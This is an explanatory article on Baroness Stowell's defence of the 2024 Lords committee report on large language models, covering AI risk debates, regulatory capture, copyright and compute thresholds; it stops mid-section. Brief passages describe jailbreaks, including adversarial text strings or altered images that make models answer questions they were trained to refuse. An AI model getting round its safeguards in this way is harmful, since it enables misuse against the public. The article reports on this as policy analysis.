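# Baroness Stowell's public defence of the Lords report on generative AI

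## The Lords report and Stowell's part in it

*Large language models and generative AI* is a report on the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, published on 2 February 2024 by the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code. The report's best-known finding is that the British government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and needed to give more thought to commercial opportunity and more immediate harms. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, defended that finding in public and has continued to address AI since leaving that role.

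Stowell has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, since January 2011. From July 2014 to July 2016 she was Leader of the Lords, the minister who manages the government's business there. According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page, she chaired the committee from 19 January 2022 to 30 January 2025. In *The Future of News (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2025), published in Hansard, the official record of debates, she attributes her departure to the yearly rotation of members and congratulates her successor, Baroness Keeley. Stowell sat without a party between February 2018 and July 2021. She is now a Conservative, and Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Stowell of Beeston* profile listed her as one in December 2025. The government she criticised in February 2024 was therefore her own party's.

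A select committee is a cross-party group of members of Parliament or peers that takes evidence on a subject and makes recommendations. The government must respond to the recommendations but need not follow them. The committee cannot change the law or direct a department, but it can publish its findings, ask again, and call ministers in to explain themselves. Ministers have two months to reply, as Antoniou notes in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (2024), but in this case they took longer. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page, which lists the inquiry's papers, the government's response was published on 2 May 2024, three months after the report.

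### The inquiry and its ten recommendations

The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, and Parliament's inquiry page gave 5 September as the deadline for written submissions. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists four witnesses at the first hearing, on 12 September: Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce; Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute; Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; and Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI. The hearings ended on 28 November, when the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, appeared. The committee's thirteen members heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence. They also held roundtables with small and medium-sized businesses and visited Google and UCL Business. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised them.

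The committee studied LLMs as a "comparatively contained case study" of generative AI and looked only three years ahead. That period suits questions about regulators' budgets or copyright licences better than questions about where the technology will end up. The committee's verdicts on risk are best read with that limit in mind.

The members described their task as a "Goldilocks problem" of regulating neither too early nor too late. Their example of regulating too early was the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a motorcar waving a flag. Their example of regulating too late was the seatbelt, which was invented in 1885 but did not become compulsory for British drivers until 1983.

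The ten recommendations, in brief, were these:

1. Prepare quickly for a long period of international competition and technological turbulence.
2. Guard against regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The committee wanted competition to be an explicit aim of AI policy. It also wanted tighter governance and more transparency at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, and at the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in November 2023 to test advanced models and later renamed the AI Security Institute.
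3. Treat the arguments over open and closed models with care. Anyone can download and modify an open model; a closed one is available only through its developer's service.
4. Rebalance strategy towards opportunity.
5. Boost compute (the chips, data centres and software needed to train and run AI models), skills and university spinouts, and explore a sovereign LLM. Sovereign capability means a country's ability to build or run important AI systems without depending on foreign firms.
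6. Support copyright: settle the disputes definitively, by legislation if necessary, and let rightsholders check whether developers have used their work.
7. Address near-term risks, meaning harm expected within three years, mostly from making existing crimes and abuses easier.
8. Review catastrophic risks (harm on the scale of more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage) and make safety tests mandatory for high-risk, high-impact models. Existential risk, a global threat to human life, was in the committee's view an exaggerated concern.
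9. Empower regulators with faster central support and, for some of them, new powers to investigate and punish.
10. Regulate proportionately, learning from the US, the EU and China without copying them, and start with accredited standards and common auditing methods.

The report calls for more state intervention than its reputation suggests, including compulsory tests, stronger regulators and a possible new copyright law. The complaint about "safety" concerned a narrow reading of the word.

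### The press statement of 2 February 2024

Stowell's statement accompanied the report, and the Press Association quoted it at length in a story that LBC published as *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out on tech 'goldrush'* (2024). She began by saying that LLMs would probably have a profound effect on society, comparable to the introduction of the internet. The committee made the same comparison in the report's executive summary.

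Her second claim was that the government must not miss opportunities, least of all "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks". The committee had been more guarded, considering catastrophic risks unlikely within three years but declining to rule them out. Stowell added that the country must address risks to benefit at all, and that the response should be "proportionate and practical". Editors picked up her phrase about the UK "missing out on a potential AI goldrush". The executive summary used plainer language, referring to falling behind competitors and depending on overseas firms.

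Stowell then said that one lesson of the internet is the danger that a few companies will dominate. She wanted the government to make sure that "exaggerated predictions of an AI driven apocalypse", which she attributed to "some of the tech firms", did not lead it to close down open-source AI or shut out smaller developers. She also warned of regulatory capture in a field where regulators would be "scrabbling to keep up". The report's executive summary warns of regulatory capture and, under a separate recommendation, calls existential fears exaggerated. Stowell went further by connecting the two, presenting talk of apocalypse as one way established firms might obtain the rules they want. She clearly implied bad faith but did not accuse any company of it.

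She stayed close to the committee's view of present dangers. She was most concerned that LLMs could speed up existing crimes and abuses, and she named cyber attacks and doctored images used in the sexual exploitation of children. She thought ministers should work on those and not "become distracted by sci-fi end-of-the world scenarios". She left out terrorism, disinformation, discrimination and data protection, all of which the committee had listed.

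Her last substantive point was about copyright. She argued that LLMs' need for massive datasets does not entitle their developers to use whatever they find without permission or payment, and that the government could "get a grip of" the issue quickly. The committee agreed with the principle but had conceded that the legal issues were complex.

Stowell's statement differs most from the report on safety testing. The committee had called reliance on voluntary commitments from a few firms "naïve" and wanted mandatory testing. The Press Association mentioned this in its story, but Stowell's quoted remarks left it out, along with the committee's worry that nobody had agreed on warning signs for catastrophic risk. Someone who read only her statement would think the report less cautious than it is.

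Press coverage focused on either the AI "goldrush" or copyright. Silicon UK's *Lords: UK Risks Missing Out On AI 'Goldrush'* took the first approach, as did Decision Marketing's sharper *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'* and Computing's milder *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs*. Tobitt (2024), in *Copyright, news and gen AI*, covered copyright for news publishers, and Computer Weekly's *AI: House of Lords focuses on copyright and transparency* also covered openness about models. Law360's *Ban Copyright Exploitation In AI Models, Lords Urge UK Gov't* (2024) overstated the committee's request, which was for new legislation only if it proved necessary.

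None of these headlines mentions regulatory capture, mandatory tests or the crimes that LLMs make easier, although some of the articles do further down. DSIT rejected the criticism the same day. Industry observers told Tech Monitor that the report surprised them, because the government had been relatively hands-off in regulating AI. Their surprise is fair as far as legislation goes, but the committee was mainly criticising where ministers were putting their attention.

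The reports that quote Stowell draw on the written statement. She is not known to have added to it in any broadcast or newspaper interview.

### What she had said before the evidence

Six months earlier, on 24 July 2023, Stowell had spoken in a Lords debate on advanced AI. The inquiry was seventeen days old and its first hearing was seven weeks away. Hansard's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the full speech, which already contained much of her later statement. She told peers that "we must not allow scaremongering about the future to be a distraction" from the opportunities and risks of the present. She wanted to ensure that power did not end up "concentrated in a few people's hands". She raised concerns from news publishers and other creative businesses about their intellectual property, and asked the minister what the government was doing about payment. She also spoke about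 securing a British advantage in "the AI race".

Stowell held her general outlook before any of the 41 witnesses spoke, so it did not come from their evidence. A sceptic could fairly say that the inquiry found what she, as its chair, expected.

Some things changed between the two texts, however. In July she faulted the technology companies for their "rosy outlook" but did not say who was responsible for the "doom-saying about the imminent collapse of civilisation". By February she was tracing predictions of apocalypse to some of those same companies. The July speech also does not mention regulatory capture or the defence of open-source AI, both of which were central to the report. Her July warning about "overmighty tech firms releasing technologies they cannot control" does not appear in the later text, and is close to the fears she would later ask ministers not to dwell on.

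The criticism of the government was also new. In July, Stowell promised to examine whether regulators and officials could deliver the government's White Paper on AI, and she did not complain of too much attention to safety. The summit at Bletchley Park and the launch of the AI Safety Institute, two of the most visible signs of the government's interest in extreme risks, came only in November. Most likely, Stowell held the general argument before the inquiry, took from the inquiry the mechanism (capture, through rules against open models), and aimed the argument at the government in response to events. Twelve other members also put their names to the report, but this counts for less because she had already presented the need to "separate hype from reality" as "the committee's view" in July.

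### Whose words, and when

In that July speech, it is easy to confuse Stowell's own views with the committee's. She presented the call to separate hype from reality as the committee's. A minute or two later, speaking for herself, she remarked on "how convenient it is to the big tech bros" that the technology baffles most people.

The report contains the committee's agreed findings, and Stowell's letters to ministers carry similar weight where she signed for her colleagues. The press statement and the speeches she made as chair carry the committee's authority, but the emphasis and wording are hers. Her statements about AI since 30 January 2025 are personal opinion, except where she was presenting work that the committee finished while she was chair.

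- **6 February 2024.** Four days after publication she chaired a hearing with Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, which appears in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024).
- **22 March 2024.** Lord Holmes had introduced a bill to regulate AI. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) she recommends the report to the House and tells peers that she will "draw heavily on it" in her speech.
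- **2 May 2024.** In a letter to Donelan, Stowell (2024) answered the government's response, with some praise and a severe passage on copyright.
- **9 May 2024.** She pressed the copyright point in the chamber. In Hansard's *AI: Intellectual Property Rights* (2024) she describes the letter as written "on behalf of" the committee, which settles its status.
- **29 October 2024.** She wrote as chair to Sarah Munby, the senior civil servant at DSIT. Labour had by then replaced the Conservatives in government.
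- **21 November 2024.** She opened the Lords debate on the report, in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), and the inquiry formally closed the same day. As Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* has it, she told the new government to avoid policies that "limit open source AI development or exclude innovative smaller players". The wording barely differs from her February statement to the old one.
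- **16 January 2025.** Two weeks before leaving the chair, she spoke on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, an exchange that Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* page also carries.
- **13 June 2025.** She opened a debate on the last report of her time as chair, on the difficulty AI and creative technology companies have in growing. Hansard's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025) preserves its subtitle, "less talk, more action".
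- **16 June 2026.** The US government had forced the withdrawal of two models made by the American company Anthropic. Westminster Brief's *Baroness Stowell of Beeston* archive attributes to her a question in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The speaker wanted to know whether ministers had asked Anthropic if it was fixing a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that threatened cyber security.
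- **23 July 2026.** She was on the Lords Whips' list of speakers for *Thursday, 23 July 2026*, for Baroness Kidron's debate on technology policy and national sovereignty. She opened by telling peers that she wanted "to concentrate on artificial intelligence".

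## Her argument that government worried too much about distant risks

Stowell never laid out her case against the government's priorities as a formal argument. Her two main speeches of 2024 and the committee's report supply the parts of one:

1. Large language models matter about as much as the internet did.
2. During 2023 the government turned its attention to high-stakes AI safety.
3. That attention came at the expense of commercial opportunities and near-term harms.
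4. The worst outcomes are remote.
5. Ministers should therefore rebalance policy towards opportunity.

In March 2024, Stowell (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* told peers that a recent focus on "existential sci-fi scenarios" had produced too narrow a view of AI safety. She said safety alone would not give Britain the "commercial heft" to shape international norms. She added that she did not wish to downplay the risks, and named cyberattacks, synthetic child sexual abuse material, bias and discrimination as problems that needed quick action. She also asked for "proper safety tests for the riskiest models", which she did not mention in her quoted remarks in February.

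By November 2024 she was addressing a Labour government and no longer complained of a shift towards safety, but her conclusion had become stronger. According to Hansard, she said that "the greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities" and that Britain would fall behind if it focused "solely on managing risks". Neither the Labour government nor its Conservative predecessor had proposed doing so. She closed the debate by saying that policy should be "driven by the opportunities mitigating the risks as we go along".

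Ministers accepted the comparison with the internet, and Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, repeated it in her letter to Stowell of 17 April 2024. The comparison gives little support to either side, since a technology that brings as much change as the internet did could also do damage on that scale. The two sides disagree about the other steps in Stowell's argument.

### Where the government's attention went in 2023

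The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee based its case on a timeline. In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce to build British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems that include LLMs. In April it gave the taskforce £100 million and a remit that included sovereign capability and the adoption of safe models. In June the Prime Minister announced a global summit on AI safety. In July DSIT said it had disbanded the AI Council, whose outside experts had advised on growth and adoption since 2019. In September ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its role in evaluating risk, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closed two days later. At the November summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, while its work on public sector AI and British capability stayed in DSIT.

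A body set up largely to build capability had become a safety institute by the end of the year, which strongly suggests a change of priorities. Viscount Camrose told the committee that ministers had closed the two advisory groups for the sake of agility, but this also removed people whose job was to take the wider view.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who had co-chaired the government's 2017 AI review, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that since March the government had been "looking down the tunnel of safety and security risks". Her testimony deserves somewhat less weight because she had sat on the disbanded AI Council and admitted that she now followed government policy mainly through the press. Stowell had also opened the questioning by mentioning "an apparent shift" towards safety, so Hall was agreeing with a suggestion Stowell had already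 made. Hall then qualified her account, saying that public funding for AI research and doctoral training had continued and that "it is not like everything has stopped". When Stowell asked whether the taskforce should broaden its agenda, Hall said that would be the wrong thing to do and that she wanted a new council alongside it.

Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, gave the official reply to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November. She said she understood the complaint, because her part of government had spent much of the summer preparing for the summit, but she denied that other work had stopped. She said government had to balance present harms such as bias and disinformation, longer-term safety, and "the massive opportunities", and that plenty of officials were keen to do so. She was defending her employer, but the committee itself found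 programmes that supported her account, including a £400,000 challenge on fairness in AI and a scheme to help businesses adopt the technology. Camrose conceded only that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk.

Government funding also supports McLean's position. Camrose said the AI Safety Institute's budget was about £400 million to the end of the decade, including £100 million for the first two financial years. The government announced £900 million for computing in March 2023 and another £500 million that November, the month of the safety summit. Together these come to £1.4 billion, about three and a half times the Institute's budget.

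That ratio makes the government look slightly better than it should. Part of the £1.4 billion was for an exascale machine, a very large general-purpose scientific supercomputer, and Lord Vallance, Labour's science minister, later warned peers in Hansard not to conflate exascale with AI compute. The April 2024 response put the AI Research Resource, the part built for AI, at £300 million, with the November £500 million to expand it. On that count, AI compute received about twice as much as the Institute. Some of that compute may also have served safety research, but the government's totals don't show a separate share for safety, so nobody can calculate the exact split from them.

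Even the lower ratio does not suggest that safety dominated the budget. The committee asked ministers to "recalibrate" their "political rhetoric and attention" and to put responsible innovation first in funding decisions. It had good evidence about rhetoric and attention but much less about funding.

### What that attention cost

DSIT rejected the committee's criticism on the day of publication. Its spokesperson said in LBC's story that "the future of AI is safe AI" and that Britain could take advantage of AI's opportunities only by addressing "the risks of today and tomorrow". The department cited its new AI Opportunity Forum and said it spent more than any other government on safety research.

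This reply misses the point in dispute. Stowell had said in the same story that the country must address risks in order to benefit, but she and DSIT disagreed about which ones. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system will want to know that it is accurate, secure and fair, so work on those qualities plausibly speeds adoption. It is much less obvious that the hospital would delay buying until the problem of superintelligence is solved.

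The committee also heard the reverse argument, that commercial work helps safety. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told members that the skills people gain by working on commercial models are often the ones that safety work needs. On this view, a country without an AI industry would struggle to staff a safety institute. Both claims can be true, in which case the two goals conflict less than either side implied.

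Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, made a better case for the government than DSIT did. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that putting national security first was "a sequencing challenge". He said experts were warning of potentially serious increases in some national security risks, and that delay could do harm. He gave the example of WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and cost about £90 million. He said he would build capacity in other areas at the same time, but he had only ten frontier AI specialists, and he had learned from start-ups that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing". Baroness Harding, a committee member, was unconvinced. She pointed out that his advisory board had no ethicist and doubted that a team made up only of AI researchers could build proper guardrails.

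The first risks Hogarth targeted were cyber and biological attacks. The committee listed cyber attack first among near-term dangers and biological release first among catastrophic ones. Stowell's description of a government distracted by science fiction therefore fits some of the talk around the summit better than it fits the taskforce's declared programme.

There is some evidence that the focus on distant risks had drawbacks. Jeremy Silver, who ran the innovation agency Digital Catapult, said that officials had left other work to prepare for the summit. Hall noted that Britain had slipped from third to fourth in the Tortoise index of national AI readiness, behind Singapore, but a fall of one place is very weak evidence about the effect of a few months' summit planning. The committee asked the government whether it was expanding its defences against the near-term harms of cyber crime, terrorism,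 abuse imagery and disinformation. The government declined to give details and listed its existing programmes. That answer is unsatisfactory, but it does not prove neglect. The weakest part of Stowell's argument is that the committee's chapter on strategy names no programme that lost money to safety work.

The disagreement soon eased. After the UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) appeared on 2 May, Stowell wrote that the committee was pleased ministers agreed with its view of "the stakes, trends and overarching approach". Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that the government was pursuing "a balanced strategic approach", though neither of them offered a way to measure balance.

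### How remote the worst risks are

To describe the size of possible harms, the committee borrowed the scale in the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of serious emergencies.

| Level | Cost to the economy | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions of pounds | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions of pounds | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
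| Moderate | Hundreds of millions of pounds | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions of pounds | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |

It expected the near-term security risks to fall between minor and moderate. By cost, WannaCry would count as limited.

The committee described three plausible routes to catastrophe. The first was biological or chemical attack. Researchers had shown that LLMs could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm, although an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. The second was cyber tools that could improve themselves and act with little supervision, and the third was the sudden failure of a model connected to critical infrastructure. Most of the evidence suggested that such events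 were less likely within three years, but the committee would not rule them out.

The Lords report defines catastrophe inconsistently. Paragraph 130 sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, while the conclusion in paragraph 140 refers to thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. A cyber attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would meet only the first definition. Because more events meet that definition, the committee's judgement that catastrophe is "not likely" is a stronger claim if it rests on paragraph 130.

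A larger problem is that nobody had agreed on warning signs. McLean explained that this was because no one had "an engineer's description" of the path from current AI to catastrophe, whereas she could describe in detail how one case of swine flu might become a pandemic. Without such a description, any estimate is a matter of judgement, and officials have no agreed sign that they should revise it. Stowell was more confident than the evidence allowed when she called the risks "far-off and improbable".

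The committee was firmer about existential risk, judging it "almost certain" that no existential event would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would happen within a decade. It also gave the risk a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)".

On the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means 95 per cent or more, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent, and a "remote chance" is 5 per cent or less. The committee's chapter on risk cites no such scale for its probability words. An official who used the yardstick would still take "highly likely" not to happen within a decade to mean a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it does. That is well above a "remote chance", the term the committee used in the same paragraph. Members probably had a smaller figure in mind, since they thought existential fears were exaggerated.

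### Small chances and limited attention

Lord Lipsey, another committee member, raised the main objection to Stowell's view during the inquiry. He told Hall that risk depends on both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. A meteor strike that wiped out the earth is very unlikely, but many people think it deserves precautions. Hall addressed only the likelihood, replying that AI would not massacre humanity, at least "in our lifetimes".

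Multiplying the two dimensions gives the expected loss. Britain has about 67 million people, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an event that killed them all amounts to 6,700 expected deaths, more than thirty times the 200 deaths at the top of the committee's "moderate" band. Preparation that lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*, at a cost *C*, is worthwhile on average when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. When *L* is enormous, even a slight reduction in probability can justify a large expense. Starting early also matters because nobody can learn from an extinction, and safeguards that take years to develop would come too late if a government waited for clear proof.

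Stowell's side can accept the formula but dispute the values put into it. The relevant figure is the *reduction* in probability, which may be close to zero if nobody knows which measures work. Another input is the time of ministers and officials, who could spend it on harms already under way. Hall thought regulating facial recognition and dealing with deepfakes mattered more. Lyric Jain, who founded the counter-disinformation company Logically, told the committee that $1,000 could now buy a campaign comparable to the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 US election, which he estimated had cost $10 million or more. Multiplying guessed probabilities by vast losses can also make almost any imagined disaster look urgent.

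Limited attention is a good reason to refuse open-ended speculation, but not to refuse work that takes little effort and would show whether the danger is growing. Defining warning signs is one example, and the committee wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish a set "as an immediate priority".

In February 2024 Stowell told ministers not to be distracted by "sci-fi" scenarios, while her committee was calling for mandatory safety tests. In November, however, she publicly asked for "better early warning indicators" of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failure. She said these indicators mattered more because AI "will increasingly be able to direct itself". She also repeated the call for mandatory tests, provided they applied only to the largest and riskiest models.

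She can reconcile these statements by saying that "sci-fi" meant extinction and the indicators were for lesser catastrophes. The committee drew the same distinction. It is hard to maintain in practice, because systems that direct themselves are also central to the fear of losing control. The policies she supported were more cautious than her slogans, since someone has to build an early warning system before the danger arrives, which does not fit a policy of mitigating risks "as we go along".

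### The objections of Strasburger and Griffiths

In the November debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger argued that the risk of extinction deserved concern. He worried more about humans losing control of the technology than about misuse. Hansard records him saying that with existential risks "we do not get a second chance", and he borrowed a comparison with fire insurance from the Astronomer Royal, Lord Rees. He said the assurance about the next three years did not comfort people who hoped to live longer than that. He also complained that the committee had given existential risk seven paragraphs out of 259 and had then expressed a hope that concern would decline.

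Counting paragraphs is a weak test, because the committee wrote another thirteen paragraphs on catastrophic risk. His complaint about hope is stronger, because the committee expected concern to fall as understanding grew, when better understanding could just as easily show that the danger is real.

Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a member of the committee, recalled that its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, had urged members at the outset to focus on the positive, and that he himself had disagreed. He cited Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once Germany had stopped work on an atomic bomb, and asked peers to listen to people inside AI who raised similar alarms. His disagreement shows that the report's agreed text did not reflect some real unease.

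Vallance took no side on whether AI poses an existential risk. He quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", but also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn of the danger. He said a central government team would watch for "autonomous harm", and Labour planned binding requirements for the few companies building the most advanced models.

Stowell replied that the committee had not treated risk "with any lack of seriousness". But members had learned that the argument over existential threat was part of "quite a significant power struggle" within the technology industry, and they did not want to be led into policies that concentrated power. This is a reason to check who is speaking and to examine whether firms exaggerate danger for gain, but it does not answer Strasburger. A self-interested warning can still be correct, and Strasburger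 relied mainly on Hinton, who had given up a job at Google to speak freely.

### What has changed since the evidence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that LLMs were "a piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence but could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. Game-playing programs could look 60 or more moves ahead, but a robot that sends its motors a thousand commands a second would get through 60 commands in less than a tenth of a second. People cope by deciding on a large goal, such as attending a meeting, and working out the smaller actions as they go. Some of Russell's colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to prepare, and he could not say with certainty that it would take more than 20. At the same hearing, Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere saw no strong existential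 risk from LLMs.

The gap Russell described had begun to narrow by November 2024. According to Hansard, Stowell told peers that within a few months models had made huge advances in mathematics and reasoning, and that they were increasingly able to work autonomously. In the same debate Lord Tarassenko, who works on AI for healthcare, described new techniques that lead a model through a problem in structured steps. Reasoning through a question is still a long way from carrying out a plan against human resistance, which was Russell's concern, but one reason for thinking the danger distant had weakened within ten months of the report.

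Russell's warning about weak safeguards has held up better. He told the committee that an unintelligible string of text, or an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower, could make a model answer questions that its developers had trained it to refuse. In June 2026 ministers still faced a question in the Lords about whether Anthropic was fixing a jailbreak that threatened cyber security. That supports the committee's concern with near-term misuse.

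Testing had also advanced by the November 2024 debate. Vallance told peers, according to Hansard, that the AI Safety Institute could now examine leading companies' models before and after release, and that it had just published a detailed report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such tests could supply some of the warning signs that McLean had said did not exist. But they still depended on companies' willingness to take part, and the committee had wanted testing to be compulsory.

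The committee's three-year outlook ends in February 2027. It has already proved right that large leaps in capability were possible in that time. Three years without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence that it judged the risk correctly. If one forecaster had put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent and another at 20 per cent, those three years would shift the odds that the first was right rather than the second by less than a fifth. Nor could we tell from them whether safety work had helped to prevent one. The committee's ten-year judgement on existential risk, which matters more to Stowell's claim that the danger is "far-off", runs until early 2034.

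## Her argument about competition, regulatory capture and copyright

Stowell distrusted talk of catastrophe both because she thought catastrophe was remote and because she feared such talk would help the largest AI companies keep smaller ones out of the market.

Her argument starts with a company that already has a leading model and warns ministers that such models could be disastrous. Officials cannot assess the warning, so they ask people who can, many of whom work for the leading companies or recently did. Ministers then bring in rules that require expensive tests, paperwork and lawyers. A very large company can easily afford these, but a start-up or a small team that wanted to release an open model gives up. This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere.

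In paragraphs 43 to 49 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described three routes to regulatory capture. The familiar one is lobbying, in which a firm asks for a rule that suits it. The second is dependence, in which officials who lack technical knowledge take their standards from a narrow pool of industry experts. The third is groupthink, which can arise without outside pressure if a department settles on one view of AI and stops testing it. A remedy for one may not work for another. Publishing ministers' meetings would expose lobbying but would not help an official who cannot follow a technical standard, and better training would do little in a department where everybody already agrees.

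The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", but Stowell was predicting capture and had not yet found a case of it. The evidence mostly concerned closer contact between industry and government, such as calls for more staff exchanges and reports that big tech firms were funding the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI policy in Washington. The committee named no British rule that had shut out a small developer, and one would have been hard to find because Britain had no AI statute.

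### Where her wording came from

In March 2024 Stowell told peers she feared repeating the mistakes that had led to one firm dominating search, "a couple of firms controlling social media" and no UK-based cloud service. Six months earlier, Ben Brooks of Stability AI had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the digital economy had "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Stowell changed the point about cloud computing from there being too few providers to there being no British one. She credited Stability AI by name that November.

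Brooks also asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee's main recommendation on competition is nearly the same, but omits "open innovation" and adds that ministers should not back open models at the expense of closed ones. The committee therefore took a central policy from a company while warning against relying on industry for policy, though it removed the part that most favoured that company.

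Her phrase "far-off and improbable risks" closely follows wording from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. Von Thun (2023) wrote in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* that AI giants could distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks such as planetary extinction". The committee quoted most of that phrase.

Von Thun's concern was broader than Stowell's. He warned that regulation could push smaller firms out of the market, but he also expected dominant companies to persuade policymakers to weaken the rules. His remedies included separating the ownership of cloud infrastructure from that of foundation models. Stowell borrowed his description of the problem but adopted nothing so drastic. Light regulation protects small firms from costly rules, but it does not stop a large firm from obtaining rules that are too weak.

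Some of those who warned about regulatory capture stood to gain financially from lighter rules on new entrants. Stability AI developed open models, and Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz warned the committee about a "government-protected cartel" resting on speculative claims of risk. It also told the committee that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully trace how a model reaches its answers. That was false, as one of the firm's partners later admitted, and the committee's report still described models as black boxes.

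A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is true. The warning about concentration is better supported than the one about black boxes, because people with less at stake agreed with it. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, concluded that a healthy market needed both open and closed models at the frontier. Neil Lawrence, who holds the DeepMind chair at Cambridge but gave evidence independently, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Wheeler (2026) argued that the global market was rapidly consolidating around firms that control data, computing power and distribution.

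Goldstein and Salib (2026), by contrast, argue that some market power in AI might be good and that the industry is highly innovative despite having only a few players. This is a fair reply to the claim that a small number of firms must mean stagnation, but a weaker one to Stowell, because firms that compete fiercely over products can still want the same rules to keep others out.

### Competition as a goal, with no new regulator

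The committee wanted officials to assess how each new policy or standard would affect competition, have critics challenge their proposals before adopting them, and publish draft technical standards for consultation. It also wanted more openness about conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce had invested in AI companies and told members that he had reviewed every holding with DSIT's most senior civil servant and sold some of them. The committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy. It asked for a public statement within six months of any such appointment confirming that safeguards were in place.

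Donelan replied in May 2024 that competition was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation. She added that a bill before Parliament would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over firms with entrenched market power. She also said that the AI Safety Institute had brought expertise into government by hiring researchers with experience at leading AI companies. Such hiring reduces dependence on outside advisers, but it could worsen groupthink if the recruits share their former employers' outlook. Donelan did not promise any of the internal challenges the committee had proposed.

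Stowell opposed creating an AI authority, the main proposal in Lord Holmes's bill of March 2024, and wanted existing regulators to do the work. But in the committee's own survey of ten regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists or AI governance specialists, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. Regulators are most likely to be captured through dependence on companies when they have nobody who can question those companies' claims. A single authority could pool scarce experts, but it would also give lobbyists a single target. Stowell did not address this trade-off in her speech. She asked for better-resourced regulators and, in November, for progress on the central teams meant to support them.

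She also told the Labour government, as Hansard records, that alignment with the EU "should not be pursued for its own sake". She reported that many US technology firms and investors preferred Britain's approach, and that the EU's approach had made some investors hesitate. Those witnesses have an obvious interest in lighter rules. Divergence also saves a British developer less than it may seem, because a company that sells its model in the EU has to meet EU rules anyway.

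### Which developers a safety test would catch

Stowell's condition for compulsory safety tests was that they apply only to the largest and riskiest models. Which models that covers depends on the threshold, and neither she nor the committee gave a figure for it. Two laws drafted at about that time did, and both based it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million.

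A common estimate of training compute is *C* = 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Meta trained the largest version of its open model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for that training run.

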